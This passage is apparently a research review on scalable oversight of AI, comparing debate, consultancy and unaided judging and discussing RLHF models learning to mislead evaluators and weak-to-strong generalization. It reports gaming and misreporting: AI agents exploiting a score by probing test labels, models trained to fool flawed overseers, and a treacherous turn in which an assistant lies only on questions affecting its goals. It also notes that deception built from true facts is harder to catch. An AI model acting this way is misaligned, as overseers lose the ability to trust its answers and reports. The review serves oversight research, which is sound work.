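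"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. When the judge saw six random pixels of a digit, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer. This comparison was unusually fair because the judge saw six pixels either way. In most later experiments, the judge received more information with debate than without it.

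### Experiments with people, 2022 to 2025

The first tests with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a follow-up the same year, added a round of counter-arguments, but the judges still did only about as well as people who saw no arguments.

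A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear success for debate between humans. Judges, who could not see the text that the debaters saw, were right 84 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 74 per cent with a single human consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Dishonest consultants deceived them in 40 per cent of cases. When AI systems replaced the human debaters and consultants, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy.

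These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than the titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving judges no arguments, whereas Michael and colleagues compared it with a consultant who lied half the time. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study also depended entirely on the debaters for the contents of the text. Unaided, they could have done little better than guess, so 84 per cent is an improvement, but some of that improvement comes from hearing what the text contained.

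Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judges, but got good results from AI debaters. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help, and language model judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Stronger consultants made them less accurate because, as Recchia and colleagues explain, judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. Persuasive skill therefore seems to help the judge only when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

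One of Irving and colleagues' main worries was that judges would accept a false statement they already believed, whatever the opponent said. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19, using judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, both groups were more accurate with debate, although the benefit was larger for those who accepted the consensus. Consultancy also made that group considerably more confident in answers that were wrong both before and after the session.

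### How the baseline changes the verdict

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more alternatives than the earlier work, and its tasks went well beyond reading comprehension. The judges were weak language models. One baseline was the judge model answering alone, and Kenton and colleagues wrote that oversight protocols should ideally improve on it, which applies the comparative standard to machine judges.

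Debate outperformed consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But where the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently outperform the judge alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, and found it difficult to beat reliably, as Recchia and colleagues did later.

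Beating assigned consultancy is a modest achievement for debate, because it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) show in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* how much of debate's lead depends on those wrong assignments. They trained a model to debate, then used an AI judge to compare debate with three versions of consultancy.

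| What the judge saw | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Consultants for both answers, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Consultants for both answers, judged separately and then combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant on both sets of questions. When judges could read a consultant's argument for each answer, debate's advantage fell to 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Even that remaining advantage may not come from debaters being able to reply to each other, since judges were about as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates.

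Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to all the usual baselines. An unaided judge often has less information than a judge who hears a debate. Assigned consultancy is too easy to beat. Open consultancy flatters a judge who believes everything, because current models usually choose the right answer, and a future model might not. They propose to measure how much better an agent does by telling the truth than by lying:

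agent score difference = log(p) − log(r)

The probability p is what the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and r is what the judge assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.6, the score is 0.29.

A judge who always believes the agent gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero, even though such deference can produce a large gain over the unaided judge. A judge who ignores the agent and gives the truth a probability of 0.6 has a p of 0.6 and an r of 0.4, for a score of 0.41. An agent facing that judge would have more reason to be honest than one facing the judge in the first example, who listened to the agent.

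Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems in their experiment, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. For practical reasons, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors. Under their formula, the score then equals 2(p − r). Dividing this score by four and adding a half gives the judge's average probability for the truth when agents argue for each answer equally often.

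| Protocol | Score | Average probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument from one agent | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Judges scored at least 25 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but only three to five points higher than judges without help. A judge who accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer might have done better than one who watched a debate, since the model picked the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time on a sample of such problems when it could choose what to argue for.

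The drop from 81 per cent to less than 60 is the most important result in the table for the comparative standard, because it shows that help can leave a judge much worse off than no help. The judge did far worse when it could question the consultant than when it read one argument without asking anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. The size of the drop may not carry over to people, since this was one weak AI judge and the agents lied because the researchers told them to.

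### Judging debates with a manipulative side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style could sway human judges when the facts of the case stayed the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person, whom the researchers picked because many readers of the original story had suspected them. Each debater described the scene, made an accusation and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could choose which facts to emphasise but could not invent any. The judges read the debate but not the story.

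For each story, the researchers produced a plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of four styles:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts stated at the start;
- verbosity, which uses more words and supporting detail to make the same case;
- jargon, which uses legal or forensic terms to sound authoritative;
- fallacies, such as presenting a false choice between two options.

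The team gave the style to the side accusing the culprit in half the altered debates, and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half. They recruited 400 people through Prolific and paid each $4.50 to judge one debate, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. They excluded people who failed a simple question about the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369.

The styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept an altered debate only if it swung the verdict of at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and swung none the other way. This selection suits a test of vulnerability, but the average probably overstates the effect of a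 randomly chosen attempt.

The study compared manipulated debates with plain ones and had no group of unaided judges. A person who knows nothing about a story can only guess between two suspects, so the unaided baseline is about 50 per cent. The published figures imply that judges were right in 37 of the 72 plain debates and 153 of the 297 manipulated ones. Both rates are just over 51 per cent, so even the plain debates were hardly more useful than guessing.

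The two overall rates match because the styles helped the true side as often as the false one. If about equal numbers of people judged each kind, the figures imply that judges were right about 60 per cent of the time when the style supported the true accusation and about 43 per cent when it supported the false one. Judges therefore seem to have done worse than guessing when the style favoured the wrong side, though the margin is small enough that chance might explain it.

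Judges' accuracy did not vary meaningfully with their confidence. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, while the whole group was right only slightly more than half the time. In the altered debates, more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulative side.

Only 88 of the 297 people who saw an altered debate could say which side was using the manipulative style. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else, but their verdicts were no more accurate. Discounting a manipulative argument doesn't help when its conclusion is true. Nearly half of those who saw a plain debate also reported bias in it, so people were bad at telling manipulation from ordinary advocacy. Experience of judging debates did not reliably protect people from the manipulation.

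Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true accusation came first and 41 per cent when it came second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But the true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never reversed the order within a story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 per cent depending on the story, so judges may have done better when the true accusation came first only because those two stories were easier.

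### Correcting people's first answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what their judges thought before they received any help. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded research into such flights and then concluded they were not viable.

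The researchers first asked people a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft, and kept roughly equal numbers who answered correctly and incorrectly. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for a statement the researchers had assigned. Nobody could look anything up. The five experiments included 507 people after exclusions.

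| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points. Nearly five people corrected a mistake for each one who abandoned a right answer. With consultancy, changes of mind were about as likely to be harmful as helpful, but confidence rose even more than with debate. In a third experiment, 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, though it suggests that the correction might extend beyond the exact point debated.

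The starting accuracy of 41.3 per cent is a somewhat questionable baseline. It is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the researchers made sure that many participants held a misleading general belief. Among those people, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, which is still below half. The overall final score of 57.6 per cent, from 92 people, isn't clearly better than guessing either. The debate and consultancy groups also started ten points apart, and their final scores are close enough for chance to account for the difference. The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate.

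The result looks much worse when compared with the model's own accuracy. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement, but Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, chose it 85 per cent of the time without a debate. A person who accepted Sonnet's answer would have been about 28 points more accurate than the average person who read the debate. So T − H is positive, but T − max(H, M) is heavily negative.

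Combining verdicts helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

### Whether the two papers conflict

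The two studies' main findings are compatible. Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model under the same instructions and asked whether a fairly even debate was better than none. Liu and colleagues asked what happens in a debate when one side has a rhetorical advantage. If their 8.6-point shift applied to the science debates and always favoured the false statement, accuracy after the debate would fall from 57.6 to 49 per cent. That would still be above the initial 41.3 per cent, but about half the improvement would be lost. This calculation is only illustrative because the tasks are so different.

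The experiments differ on whether confident people were more accurate. In the science experiments, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone. In the detective experiment, the most confident people did no better than the rest. People who judged the detective debates also did barely better than guessing, even when nobody had manipulated the debates.

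One possible reason is that the judges had different knowledge to check the arguments against. Someone who remembers Concorde has grounds to confidently reject a claim that supersonic airliners never worked. The judges of the detective stories had only two selections of facts. The debater making the false accusation in those stories also used only true facts, while the debater on the wrong side of a science question often had to say something untrue. Deception that uses only true statements is probably harder to catch, so a capable AI that wanted to deceive a judge would have good reason to prefer it. If so, the detective stories are closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for, although four short mysteries are very little evidence.

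### Testing against the most misleading assistant

An average gain can hide what happens when the assistant is working against the judge. Let A be the accuracy of assisted judges when the assistant argues for the truth, D their accuracy when it argues for a falsehood, and d the share of questions on which it does so. Then

T = (1 − d)A + dD

and the help is worse than none once d exceeds (A − H) / (A − D).

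Suppose unaided judges are right 60 per cent of the time, an honest assistant raises this to 90, and a dishonest one lowers it to 30. If the assistant is dishonest on 5 per cent of the test questions, T is 87 per cent and the method appears to add 27 points. It would appear to help until the assistant was dishonest on half the questions. But a model capable of a treacherous turn could wait until after the test and lie only on the few questions that affected its goals. The judge would be right on those questions 30 per cent of the time, half the unaided rate.

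The comparative standard therefore needs a stricter condition for this use. The assisted judge should do better than the unaided one even with the most misleading assistant the developer has reason to expect, so D should be greater than H. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly recommend studying a protocol's worst scores as well as its average, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might let an AI escape its developers' control. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average performance, not the worst case.

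This condition matters because a developer who uses an oversight method to find out whether a model is deceptive can't assume in advance that deception is rare. People sensibly hire accountants, though a dishonest one can leave a client worse off than no accountant, because they have separate evidence that licences and lawsuits keep most accountants honest. If there is good independent evidence of a model's honesty, the average result may be enough.

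A developer can also never be sure of having tried the worst assistant. Liu and colleagues tested four styles, which they created with prompts and did not adapt to individual judges. A model that had practised on thousands of judges might find something more effective. A measured D is therefore an upper limit on how well people would do against the best manipulator. A developer can use it to show that a method is unsafe, but not that it is safe against attacks nobody has tried.

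### AI judges in place of people

Searching for the worst assistant requires many verdicts, and human verdicts are slow and expensive to obtain. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and 507 from people. If AI judges reacted to arguments as people do, developers could run most of these tests without human participants.

The evidence so far is discouraging. One kind of debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but its effects on AI judges with no assigned beliefs varied.

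| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only two AI judges in the table had statistically significant changes in accuracy, a rise for GPT-5.2 and a fall for Gemma, a small open model. All five of the larger models were more accurate after the debate than people were, although the paper's title could suggest that people are the better judges. These models had less to gain from debate because they already knew many of the facts. A developer who had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that it does harm, and would have missed the benefit to people.

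Giving the models human-like opinions did not solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a correct or mistaken general belief, the judges' initial accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent, much closer to people's. Debate then raised accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed it for Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues also told the models to revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the variation may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, AI judges with assigned personas were more accurate than the human judges they were meant to resemble.

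AI judges may still be useful for finding attacks that are worth testing on people. Liu and colleagues used them this way, and the manipulations that passed the screening moved human verdicts in the expected direction. But they didn't show people any of the manipulations that failed the screening, so nobody knows whether it picked out the more dangerous ones. The team also collected data to compare human and AI verdicts on the same debates, but left the planned analysis out of the paper.

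## Judgements used as a training reward

Training on a judge's approval also rewards wrong answers that the judge accepts, so a developer can produce a manipulative assistant without meaning to. An oversight method that beats unaided judgement on a fixed set of answers can therefore still fail once a model has learned to win the judge's approval. If it does, premise 4 is false for this use, because beating the baseline is not enough.

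### Fifty wrong answers

Suppose an unaided judge accepts 15 per cent of wrong answers and an assisted judge accepts 5 per cent. A developer who tested both on a fixed set would conclude that the help prevents two thirds of these mistakes. During training, however, a model can try many answers to the same question. If the judge accepts each wrong answer with probability b, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n wrong answers gets through is

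1 − (1 − b)^n

| Wrong answers tried | Unaided judge, b = 15% | Assisted judge, b = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 23% |
| 14 | 90% | 51% |
| 50 | 99.97% | 92% |

With the help, the model needs about three times as many attempts to have the same chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, but it can easily make that many in training. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 50 attempts, the judge would have to accept no more than about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

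The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the assisted judge accepts half of all wrong answers on one question in ten, because she knows nothing about the subject, and none on the other nine. She still accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers on average, but 50 attempts now get a wrong answer accepted on only about 10 per cent of questions, instead of 92 per cent. When mistakes cluster on particular questions, repeated attempts succeed on fewer questions than the formula predicts.

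A judge's mistakes do more damage in training when they follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it contains an invented statistic, and 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers happen to contain one. The model will produce one after about 20 wrong answers on average. Training then makes invented statistics more common on every question, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts could rise from 5 per cent towards 100. Testing the judge on answers collected before training would still give a figure of 5 per cent.

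This could even reverse the ranking of two judges. If the unaided judge's mistakes are random, the model can't learn anything from them that works on the next question. The assisted judge makes fewer mistakes at first, but if the model can learn how to cause those mistakes, the assisted judge could end up approving more wrong answers than the unaided one.

Right answers also earn the reward, so the share of rewards that goes to wrong answers depends partly on how often the model is right. Suppose both judges accept 90 per cent of right answers. If half of the model's answers are right, about 5 per cent of the answers that the assisted judge approves are wrong, compared with 14 per cent for the unaided judge. On a question so hard that only 2 per cent of the model's answers are right, the figures are 73 and 89 per cent, so even the assisted judge mostly rewards wrong answers.

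### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. It compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, the model answered QuALITY reading questions, cut down to two options each, and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote Python solutions to programming problems.

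Rating every answer by hand during training would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes for human approval. On the reading task, one substitute imitated people's earlier judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. On the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

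Human judges then evaluated the results on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

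| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved their answers more often. The last row is the acceptance rate b from the worked example, and it rose by 18 to 24 points because the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the specific reward, the evaluators of the reading task ended up less accurate than chance.

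The evaluators had not become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent, but usually failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less.

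As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

### A dispute about the 2024 result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the effect. Their full account on ICLR Blogposts concentrates on the reading task. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each story, and the reward models received none. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86 to 88 per cent as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

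In that situation a model can do little except guess and argue well, and the reward can't favour true answers over plausible ones. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with the full story and a newer model, which they also asked to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent in the original setup.

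When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for much of the improvement. Yet accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. On the programming task, the model saw an incomplete description of about 30 per cent of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

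A version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also say that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critics are right that the reading result is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which a model can often earn approval by being correct. But scalable oversight is meant for questions on which the judge cannot recognise a right answer, and the original setup represents that situation better. The arithmetic above supports the same distinction. Right answers get most of the reward when they are common and the judge recognises them, but persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy when right answers are rare or the judge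 can't tell them from wrong ones.

### Debate as a source of reward

A critic who points out wrong answers might help a judge make fewer mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate lets a weak AI judge give more accurate rewards to a stronger model. A proposer answers a problem and defends its solution, while a critic (the same strong model in a different role) decides whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution right or wrong.

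The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule and produce an exact grid. Hidden tests and answer grids determined which solutions were correct. The main comparison was with open consultancy, which has no critic. The judge's macro-F1 score averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

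| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Verdicts the judge checked, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
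| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The final column gives the share of reviewed transcripts with a correct judgement in which the judge had worked through the problem itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's view. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate.

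Where debate helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right ones as before. That is the most useful kind of improvement for training. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the gain from one critique.

However, the judge added little to the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairs, its score was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have achieved a similar result by rewarding the proposer on the critic's verdict alone. A better judge also benefited much less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score rose from 69 to 81 per cent without a critic, but only from 83 to 84 per cent with one. The gain from debate shrank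 from 14 points to about 3, and with a simpler prompt it was no longer statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train any model on these rewards, so the proposer had not learned what this critic and this judge tend to miss. Even a ten-point reduction in wrong approvals only matches the drop from 15 to 5 per cent in the worked example, where a model with 50 independent attempts still had a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong solution approved. Training could also favour solutions that the critic wrongly endorses. Most of the critics' mistakes were already of that kind, and since the proposer and the critic were the same model, they probably shared many blind spots.

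An earlier experiment by two of the researchers shows how a faulty answer key can distort such a comparison. On BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, debate appeared to raise the judge's rate of wrong approvals from 30 to 90 per cent. The researchers traced the increase to ambiguous instructions and broken tests, which failed programs that did what the instructions asked. A review done mostly by language models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Using those tests as the reward would train models to meet their faulty requirements.

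### Overseers with built-in flaws

Tests with human judges cannot easily measure how large a flaw in the judge a method can tolerate, because nobody knows exactly what a person's flaws are. Researchers in an AI safety mentoring programme avoided this problem by simulating the overseer in a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a clue and another guesses words from it. Each round has six good words and four bad ones. An automatic guesser picks words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks.

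The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to give clues, and a short program acted as the overseer. They could make this program lazy, so that it did not go through the good words, or negligent, so that it ignored some of the bad words. They could also make it biased about how similar a word is to a clue. The model could earn its reward under three arrangements:

- in direct scoring, the overseer estimates how many good words the clue will produce;
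- in consultancy, the model also lists the words it is aiming for, and the overseer checks whether the guesser will pick them all;
- with critiques, another model claims that a particular bad word will come before one of the listed words, and the overseer checks only those claims.

Consultancy made up for laziness, because the overseer no longer had to search through the good words. Critiques made up for negligence, because another model identified the dangerous bad words. Neither helped with bias, because the overseer still made the final comparison, and a biased overseer gets it wrong. When an arrangement did not make up for a flaw, the true score tended to level off during training while the overseer's score kept rising.

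The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting the flaw, using

R = Rₒ + α(Rₒ − Rᵣ)

Here Rₒ is the reward from the flawed overseer, Rᵣ is the reward a flawless overseer would give, and α sets how strongly training favours a difference between the two. When α is zero, this is ordinary training. With a more robust arrangement, the true score starts to fall only at a higher α.

Under direct scoring, the true score fell by about 0.65 words when the overseer ignored only one of the four bad words and α was 0.375. For comparison, a model trained with a flawless overseer scored about 3.3. Under consultancy, the researchers had to make the overseer ignore two bad words and double α to 0.75, and the true score still fell by only about 0.3. In both cases the overseer's own score dropped by about 0.05, so a developer who watched only that score would hardly have noticed the model getting worse.

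They also replaced the language model with a simple search that tried N random clues and kept the one the overseer scored highest. The gap between the overseer's score and the true score widened as N increased, much as the worked example predicts.

Because the flaws in this game were lines of code, the help either removed a flaw completely or did nothing about it. A real critic would find only some of the errors that a negligent person misses. The bias result is probably the most relevant to human judges, who were swayed by a debater's style in the detective stories even though an opponent was there to object. Before claiming that a successful test will carry over to real use, the researchers recommend explaining how the method makes up for a particular weakness and why it would still do so there. An average gain over unaided judgement does not show either of these things.

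### When the student surpasses the labeller

Supporters of the comparative standard could reply that a model trained on imperfect judgements may learn what the judge was trying to reward and ignore the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on true answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model usually became more accurate than the weak one.

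Their explanation is that a strong model already represents a lot of information about the task, so the labels only have to indicate which part of it to use. For instance, a model that can write complicated code may already represent whether the code does what the user asked.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on true answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap, and the PGR is 0.5. The formula is like the one for the share of the expert gap closed, but with the model trained on true answers in place of the expert.

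Calculating the measure requires ground truth both to train the model that sets the ceiling and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that only a superhuman model can do. So the measure can show that a training method works on questions with known answers, but applying the result to harder questions again relies on premise 3.

When GPT-4 was the student and its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, ordinary training typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much worse when the student had to learn which chatbot replies people prefer, the task that matters most for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

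### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Whether a student can surpass its labeller depends heavily on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose a labeller gets 20 per cent of the labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, so a student that learns the general pattern could be right on nearly every new example, for a PGR close to 1. But if the mistakes all come from the labeller approving every answer that contains an invented statistic, a student can match the labels perfectly by learning to approve those answers too. It will then score 80 per cent, for a PGR of zero.

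In the 2023 experiments, the weak model made more mistakes on the examples it found harder, and the student still recovered much of the gap. So the effect can survive some systematic error. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate. Their strong models may not have had an easy way to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will have learned a great deal about how people think and what fools them. It could learn to predict what the rater will say more easily than what is true.

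The labels in these experiments also stayed fixed while the student trained. If a developer uses the student to reward another model, that model can learn to exploit whatever mistakes the student still makes.

In April, the newsletter *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) covered a much higher score from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to find better training methods for a pair of small models. On a task about preferences between chat replies, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

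The agents did not have the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. The true labels therefore helped to select the winning method, which is the kind of leak that Cotra's rule against expert help should exclude. Although the score was based on true labels, it became unreliable once agents could optimise against it. Some exploited it more directly by changing their prediction on one test example and inferring the true label from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them.

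The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions. Another good method worked on the mathematics but failed on the programming. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's knowledge well enough. Near-complete recovery is therefore possible on one task with small models, but nobody has shown it at the scale where developers would need it, or with human labellers whose mistakes the student can predict.

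Developers can combine better judges with better methods of learning from flawed ones. Ansh suggests this in a LessWrong post, which treats the two as parts of the same research programme. For example, a person could compare two answers with the help of AI critiques, and the developer could train only on the comparisons that person felt confident about. This would remove many doubtful labels but keep confident mistakes, which were common in the combined votes of Anthropic's 2022 participants.

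Ansh also proposes testing both approaches against models that a separate team has trained to undermine them, and is unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would pass. Ordinary tests on questions with known answers could miss a treacherous turn here too.

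## Two constructed cases in which every available check is passed

The experiments described so far scored people or models against known answers. Premise 3 is that a method that does well on such questions will also do well on questions whose answers nobody can check. No score can confirm this directly, so researchers have looked for cases in which it would be false. In one, an AI guards a diamond, and two ways of reporting on the diamond differ only where nobody can check. In the other, a debater defends a false conclusion with an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake.

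### Just past the best humans

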